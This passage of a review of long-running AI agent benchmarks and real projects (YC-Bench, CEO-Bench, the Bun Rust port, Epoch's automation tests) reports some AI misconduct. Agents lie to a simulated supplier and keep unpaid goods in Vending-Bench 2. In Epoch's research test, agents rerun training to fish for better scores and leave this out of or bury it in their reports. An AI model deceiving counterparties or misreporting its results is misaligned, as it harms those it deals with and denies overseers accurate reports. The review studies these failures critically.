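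Sonnet still had the relevant context, because its rules were one turn old and on the scratchpad. It had also worked out the right lesson. It may have been overconfident, since an agent that is sure of success sees little reason to inspect a contract, but the researchers did not ask for forecasts that could have tested this. The standing instructions may also have contributed, because they told every agent to run several contracts at once when possible, which contradicts Sonnet's second rule.

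Sonnet kept taking on too many contracts. It had about seven open on average and 16 at its peak, and 17 failed. About seven of the 17 would have succeeded if it had assigned all eight employees, and about three failed because it chose employees who were weak in that kind of work. Sonnet did not learn from the missed deadlines, even though each one was evidence that the rules were right and the rules were still visible to it.

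About two of the failures came from hostile clients that had already caused trouble, a pattern Sonnet never recorded. Lost context probably made this worse, because an earlier failure dropped out of its context after 20 turns. But Sonnet could have made a note of the failure when it happened, or looked up the client's history before accepting another contract.

Sonnet also stopped updating its scratchpad early in the run. The scratchpad still listed the company's funds as $152,000 when the balance had fallen to −$3,000 and the company was bankrupt. The simulator showed the current balance and how long the money would last at the start of every turn, so the outdated note is not clear evidence of a memory failure. Sonnet may have been too confident in its old note, or it may equally have seen the correct balance and failed to act on it.

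The most damaging mistake was taking on too much work. Sonnet had the right rule available but did not follow it. He et al. call this a gap between reasoning and execution, and it does not fit neatly under limited context, poor learning or poor calibration. They found the same gap in Grok 4.20, which noted that its money would last only another month. With six days' money left, it accepted a contract from a client for whom it had never successfully completed one.

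Sonnet went bankrupt in two of its three runs but averaged $103,000 across all three, so the third must have finished with more than $300,000.

### CEO-Bench: hidden information and delayed rewards

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a more complicated company. The agent runs a subscription-software business for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It has 34 tools and a database of 19 tables, and it can write programs to analyse the data and carry out decisions.

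The simulator hides how satisfied customers are and how much they would pay, so the agent has to infer both from cancellations, support requests and social media posts. Advertising and research cost money immediately but may take weeks to bring in a return. The market also changes as competitors improve their products and customers' preferences shift, so a strategy that works in the first month might no longer work by the sixth.

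The harness clears the record at the start of every simulated week and keeps only the standing instructions and a memory file that the agent edits. Each of the 16 models had three runs. The table gives some results from the July version of the paper.

| | Final cash in best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
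| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Simple rule-based program | $15.76 million | – |

Only the first three models ever finished a run with more money than they started with. A simple program with fixed prices and a few spending rules beat them all. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that a near-perfect strategy could reach $2.2 billion.

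However, the program had two advantages over the agents. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same random seed and reported the best, while each model had three attempts. The program also used the simulator's own table of which advertising channel works best for each group of customers, which the agents had to discover. The result shows that a simple, steady strategy can make a large profit in this market, but an ordinary manager with a few rules of thumb might not have found one.

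Delayed rewards make it hard to tell a good investment from a waste of money. In its best run, Fable 5 spent its cash down to about $626,000 by day 30, then grew it to more than $12 million. An agent that judged the strategy by its day 30 balance would have abandoned it. In GPT-5.5's best completed run, its cash rose to $6.58 million but ended at $33,000.

Chen and colleagues also asked agents every week to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three weaker models, all of which went bankrupt in every run. Good forecasts probably helped, but the comparison covers only five models, and the stronger ones also did other things better, such as putting more of their advertising money into the most effective channel.

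When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested finished below its starting balance. Agents had much less to remember in these shorter runs, so forgetting can't explain most of the difficulty. But 50 days may be too short for early investments to pay off, since Fable 5's best long run was still well below $1 million after 30 days.

### Worse results in coding harnesses

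Most of these results come from a minimal harness that Chen and colleagues wrote. They also ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where both took far fewer turns per simulated day and earned less.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the standing instructions in these harnesses, which are written for software engineering. A programmer should stop and report back after fixing a bug, but a manager has to keep looking for problems after solving the urgent ones. An agent that treats each week as a small assignment may therefore advance the clock too soon. But the researchers could not see all the details of either harness, and both also manage context differently from the minimal one. Running the minimal harness with Claude Code's instructions would help separate these explanations.

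### How much a simulated year can show

An agent can make money by exploiting the simulator. In Vending-Bench 2, language models play the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues warn that such a supplier may reward promises that a real one would not believe. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 once lied to a new supplier, saying that its previous one had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. A real supplier might check the claim, send another bill or stop dealing with the company. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, so a high score does not require dishonesty, but dishonesty may account for part of another model's balance.

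CEO-Bench avoids some of this by calculating nearly all outcomes with fixed rules, but a developer could train a model on the simulator until it learned those rules. Fable 5.2's memory of the Vending-Bench paper shows that a model can also pick up published details of a test even if nobody intended to train it for that test.

The rankings are also noisy. CEO-Bench ranks models by their best run, which rewards luck. GPT-5.6 Sol came second on that measure although its other two companies failed around day 190. A cautious owner might prefer Qwen 3.7 Max, which lost most of its money but survived all three runs. All the CEO-Bench runs used the same seed, so the ranking might change in a different simulated market. In Vending-Bench 2, the $245 gap between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is far smaller than their margins of error ($2,094 and $1,181).

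Comparisons with people are weaker still. The original Vending-Bench had one human participant, who played for five hours and finished with $844. That person completed only 67 simulated days, so models that lasted longer had more time to earn. The $63,000 figure for Vending-Bench 2 is an estimate of what a good strategy would make, not a person's result. YC-Bench and CEO-Bench compare agents with simple programs instead of people.

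A simulated month is also much less work than a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 took 70 minutes on average to run its YC-Bench company for a year. A year of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day. These tests are good evidence of how agents handle long chains of connected decisions, where an early choice of client or supplier affects what follows, but poor evidence of whether an agent can run for months while software changes, people fail to reply and equipment breaks.

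Some agents have run businesses in real time. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic reported that the model came close to success but failed in curious ways. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems invent their own businesses and try to earn real profits. Eight of the businesses listed in early December 2026 had each made between zero and four sales and lost money.

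## Real projects lasting days or weeks

People running real projects choose a job they think agents can manage, decide how to check the work and often step in when it goes wrong. They are also more likely to publish a success than a failure. To judge a long project, readers therefore need to know who supervised the agents, how people checked the result and, if possible, how many other attempts failed.

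### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Most of it used to be written in Zig, a language in which programmers free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Much of the work used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

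Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a second file. After a trial on three files, Sumner started the agents on all 1,448. Within two minutes, agents sharing a folder were undoing one another's changes. Sumner had Claude forbid the commands responsible and split the agents into four groups of 16, each group with its own copy of the code.

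Gergely, in *The Pulse*, gives approximate times for each stage.

| Stage | Time | Main source of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 3 hours | Sumner and reviewing agents |
| Stopping agents from interfering with one another | 1 day | Sumner |
| Translating the files | 2 days | Reviewing agents |
| Fixing compiler errors | 12 hours | The compiler |
| Getting the tests to run on one computer | 2 days | The tests |
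| Passing the full test suite | 2–3 days | The tests |

None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, or one for every 33 lines of the original. It also showed where each error was, so the 64 agents could fix them in parallel, and they did much of this while Sumner's team slept. The port would have been hopeless if a single error ruined the task, as the simplest model of compounding error assumes.

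At least two agents reviewed each change before it was merged. They worked in separate context windows, saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. One reviewer found code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, reviewing models were right only 53% of the time. Sumner's examples don't contradict that result, because they show bugs the reviewers caught but not how many they missed.

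The main safeguard was Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million checks. It is written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run on both versions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, called this a crucial enabling factor. Passing the tests doesn't prove that the two versions behave identically in situations the tests don't cover.

Sumner, the one engineer supervising, monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and read their output by hand. When something went wrong, Sumner usually had Claude change the instructions that produced the bad code instead of fixing the code directly. Few people could have replaced Sumner, because the work required knowing Bun extremely well.

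The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, which would take a single agent about 160 days at 50 tokens a second, so the port was fast largely because many agents worked at once. Sumner did not at first expect the port to succeed, and one success can't show how often similar ports would fail.

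### GitHub's rewrite and the Navier–Stokes proof

GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). One engineer led most of the work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

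That is about 7,600 lines a day, compared with nearly 49,000 for Bun. Line counts are a rough measure, but agents can evidently write 800,000 lines in far less than three and a half months, so most of the time probably went to other work, such as design decisions and checking.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, published on 8 September 2026, took much more work in less time. These equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. It solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they worked a combined 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

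A computer has checked the proof, so its correctness doesn't depend on trusting the agents or OpenAI. How much the agents did on their own is less clear. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people had already made one of the most important choices, the choice of method. The number of agents and hours also doesn't show how much guidance people gave or how many other problems the same system had failed to solve.

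### Why these projects suited agents

In the Bun port and the proof, agents could find out without asking a person whether they had succeeded. This makes large numbers of attempts useful. If each attempt at a difficult step in a proof has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and an exact check will identify it.

An unreliable check can spoil this advantage. Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of correct attempts but also 5% of wrong ones. If only 100 of 10,000 attempts were correct, it would accept 95 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so about five out of six accepted answers would be wrong. That reviewer would still be far more accurate than the models Cuadron and Gupta tested.

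The work also divided well because Bun's files averaged about 370 lines, which fit easily into a context window, and every agent had the same instructions in a shared guide for handling each pattern. Cotra doubts that dividing long projects will fully work, because task lists leave out much of what a team understands. A port partly avoids this problem because the old program already determines how the parts fit together, whereas agents designing a new program would have to agree on that first.

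Failed attempts wasted tokens but did little other damage. Users kept the old version of Bun until Sumner was ready to replace it, and a failed approach to a proof harms nobody.

Gergely lists three requirements for repeating the Bun port: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens without knowing how well it will work. Far fewer companies have a million tests for their old software than would like to rewrite it. Gergely also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds Fable best at hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success.

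### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Most office work has no such test suite. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports how six models did on 11 tasks of the kind that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. According to Stewart, the tasks fell into five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no help from people.

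Epoch graded the results against lists of requirements based on the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch counts this as failure because it would have rejected or sent back all of the work if it had come from an employee.

Getting from 65% to 100% may be harder than it sounds, because even a small chance of missing each requirement adds up, just as small chances of error do over the steps of a long task. Hong and colleagues add that models may already be meeting the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

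In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Limited context probably doesn't explain this mistake, because Astra had chosen the token limit itself and the missing answers were in its own results. It needed to check whether its set-up could have caused the failures.

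Fable 5.1 made a different kind of mistake when Epoch asked it for a graphic and supplied many examples of its house style. It put too much information in the chart, while a human designer drew a simple one. Fable did not pick up the restraint that the examples had in common. Models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. METR similarly found them weaker at designing evaluations than at tasks a program can score.

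The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including newer ones, and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. Even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of many benchmarks, did not produce acceptable work.

These tests do not cover everything the staff do. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. The remaining tasks were therefore more likely to be ones that models fail. The models also could not ask questions or revise a draft after comments, as a new employee could. In these tests, the models could not do the work unsupervised, but they might still save a supervisor time.

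The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports low but rising success on freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work on the same project. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the benchmark first appeared, the best agent scored 2.5%. The three newer models also had a better harness, so the rise does not come from the models alone.

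### A research project with a misleading report

Epoch also tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

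On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human researchers' improvement. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. The method seems to have come from earlier work that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents reported results that overstated their progress. When they stopped improving, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which can raise the reported score by chance even if nothing has improved. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol's report didn't mention its own repeats.

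This is a more serious problem for a supervisor than an honest failure. Someone who read only the final reports might have believed that both methods worked. Epoch found the problem by checking the submissions and reading the agents' records, which takes an expert's time and reduces the benefit of handing the research to agents.

Newer models that had probably seen the human researchers' paper in training did not match its result either. GPT-6 Astra came closest with a partial version of the published method, but did not acknowledge its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several discouraging experiments. Fable 5 did not reach the original score even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. The agents evidently also had trouble carrying out the right idea once they had it.

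### A ten-day campaign with one visit a day

In September 2026, Nijkamp and colleagues reported a more successful attempt to reproduce published research. Their agent worked for ten days, with a person checking in once a day. The research was about reinforcement learning in which a model trains on attempts made by an older version of itself, which engineers sometimes do to save time. The published result was that training collapses when those attempts are too old, and that a mathematical correction keeps training stable. The agent had to show both effects in a small model and a large one.

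The harness divided the work into seven levels, from single tool calls lasting seconds to the overall goal lasting a week. Each level had a short file that summarised the level below. The agent in charge, called the driver, read these summaries instead of raw output and could view at most 40 lines of any log. It delegated other reading and most of the programming to worker agents.

A timer started the driver 211 times, or about once every 55 minutes over the eight days when the timer was in use. Each time, the driver read the files, applied rules it had set before each experiment, decided what to do next and saved its state. The harness would not let a session end until the driver had saved.

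The driver's context was reset 47 times. After a reset, it recovered its saved state, the person's earlier decisions, the plan, the open questions and the records of current experiments. It lost any other reasoning it hadn't written down. Keeping files on disk reduces the risk of losing details through repeated summaries, but the driver could still have left something out as it kept rewriting its state file. The harness therefore also kept a journal that agents could add to but not edit.

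Early notes changed what the agents did later. Once, a worker that was supposed to watch a running job stopped before the job ended, which could leave a computer idle until the driver next woke up. The driver added a rule against this to every worker's instructions, but it happened again. The rule then became part of the harness, which prevented a worker from stopping while its job was running, and the mistake did not recur.

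So giving every worker the written rule was not enough. Similarly, in YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not follow a sensible rule one turn after writing it on its own scratchpad. Building the rule into software worked better, but this is possible only when a program can detect the mistake. A program can check whether a job is still running much more easily than whether a chart is too cluttered.

The driver also helped workers by broadening their search for a solution. After three worker sessions, the large model took 958 seconds per training step, and the workers had not found out why. The driver then listed six possible causes in order of likelihood and gave a worker new directions every half hour. Within one session, the time per step fell to 180 seconds.

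Separate agents reviewed the plans and evidence at important points, making seven critical findings in 30 reviews. One was that an agent could satisfy the scoring program without solving the task, and another was that a planned rule would have compared one training run with a temporary dip in another. GPT-6 Astra's token mistake at Epoch was the same general kind of error, so a similar review might have caught it.

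The campaign reproduced the published result using 2,215 of the 3,000 GPU hours allowed. The person supervising handled 25 questions from the agents, two or three per daily visit, and reserved some decisions for themselves. This is much less supervision than Sumner gave, but a few good answers a day can make a large difference to a research project.

Nijkamp and colleagues describe the campaign as proof that such a system can work, not as a measure of how well it works. They report only one campaign and did not repeat it without the layered files, so they can't show how much those files contributed. They also judged for themselves that the agent had forgotten nothing important. Knowing the expected result also helped the agent notice when something was probably wrong, but it could have biased the work. The agent redesigned the setting for its final comparison four times, and someone who knows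 the expected result may keep adjusting an experiment until it produces that result.

The success of Nijkamp's agent does not necessarily conflict with Epoch's results. The agent had to reproduce a pattern of collapse and stability, while Fable 5 had to match the size of an improvement. The papers also differed, and Nijkamp's agent could ask a person for help.

### Better harnesses or better models?

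Nijkamp and colleagues want the harness to keep agents from forgetting, and they also cite studies that trace many agent failures to the harness. On this view, today's models could do much more if developers gave them better records, checks and ways to recover. The opposing view is that no harness can make up for a model that doesn't understand what its results mean. This disagreement is separate from the one over whether agents should learn through notes or weight changes, because a better model can still have fixed weights.

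*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of improvement on 104 everyday tasks, such as researching a topic and then revising a slide presentation. Its harness divides each request into up to six parts, summarises earlier work, checks the final result against the request and tries to repair any faults. The table shows the effect of two of these features with the model GLM-5.2. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 1.

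| Features in use | Score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 28 minutes |
| Dividing the task | 0.804 | 38 minutes |
| Checking and repair | 0.804 | 30 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 54 minutes |

Together, the two features added five points and nearly doubled the time. Changing the model made a larger difference. With the full harness, scores ranged from 0.613 for Qwen3.6-27B to 0.821 for GLM-5.2, a gap of almost 21 points.

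The comparison leaves out part of the harness's effect. The memory features stayed on in every condition because agents ran out of context or lost track of their work without them, so these features could contribute much more than five points. The models also varied greatly in size, so the 21-point gap does not show how much a company would gain by moving from one leading model to the next. Despite the name OneDayAgent, the tasks typically took less than an hour and can't show whether the harness would keep working for days.

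The checking stage missed many faults. It approved 95 results immediately and another six after repairs, but only 58 of the 104 results received a perfect score. At least 43 results therefore passed the harness's check even though the judge found something wrong with them. In one case, the checker did notice that an agent had failed to produce the requested presentation, and the repair stage created it. Many of the faults it missed were probably harder to spot than a missing file.

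The real projects also suggest that harnesses are good at handling problems developers can describe in advance, such as losing a plan after a reset, repeating a forbidden command or stopping before a job is finished. A better model is more useful when nobody has anticipated the problem. After seeing Astra's mistake at Epoch, a developer could add a rule to check for missing answers, but the next experiment might go wrong in another way. A reviewing agent could look for unexpected faults, but it would need the same kind of judgment the working agent lacked.

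Developers can combine better memory tools with a better model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an experimental feature in Codex that keeps notes across context windows and lets the model search earlier ones. OpenAI also reported that earlier models sometimes treated a new instruction as a replacement for the original goal, and that Astra was better at adjusting its work without abandoning that goal. Customers who used both changes would see a more reliable agent but wouldn't know which change had helped.

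Researchers could separate these effects by repeating Nijkamp's campaign with an older and a newer model, each with and without the layered files. They would give both models the same published results to reproduce and report every attempt. They would also have to keep the person's help the same across runs, because an expert who answers two or three questions a day could matter more than the harness or the model.
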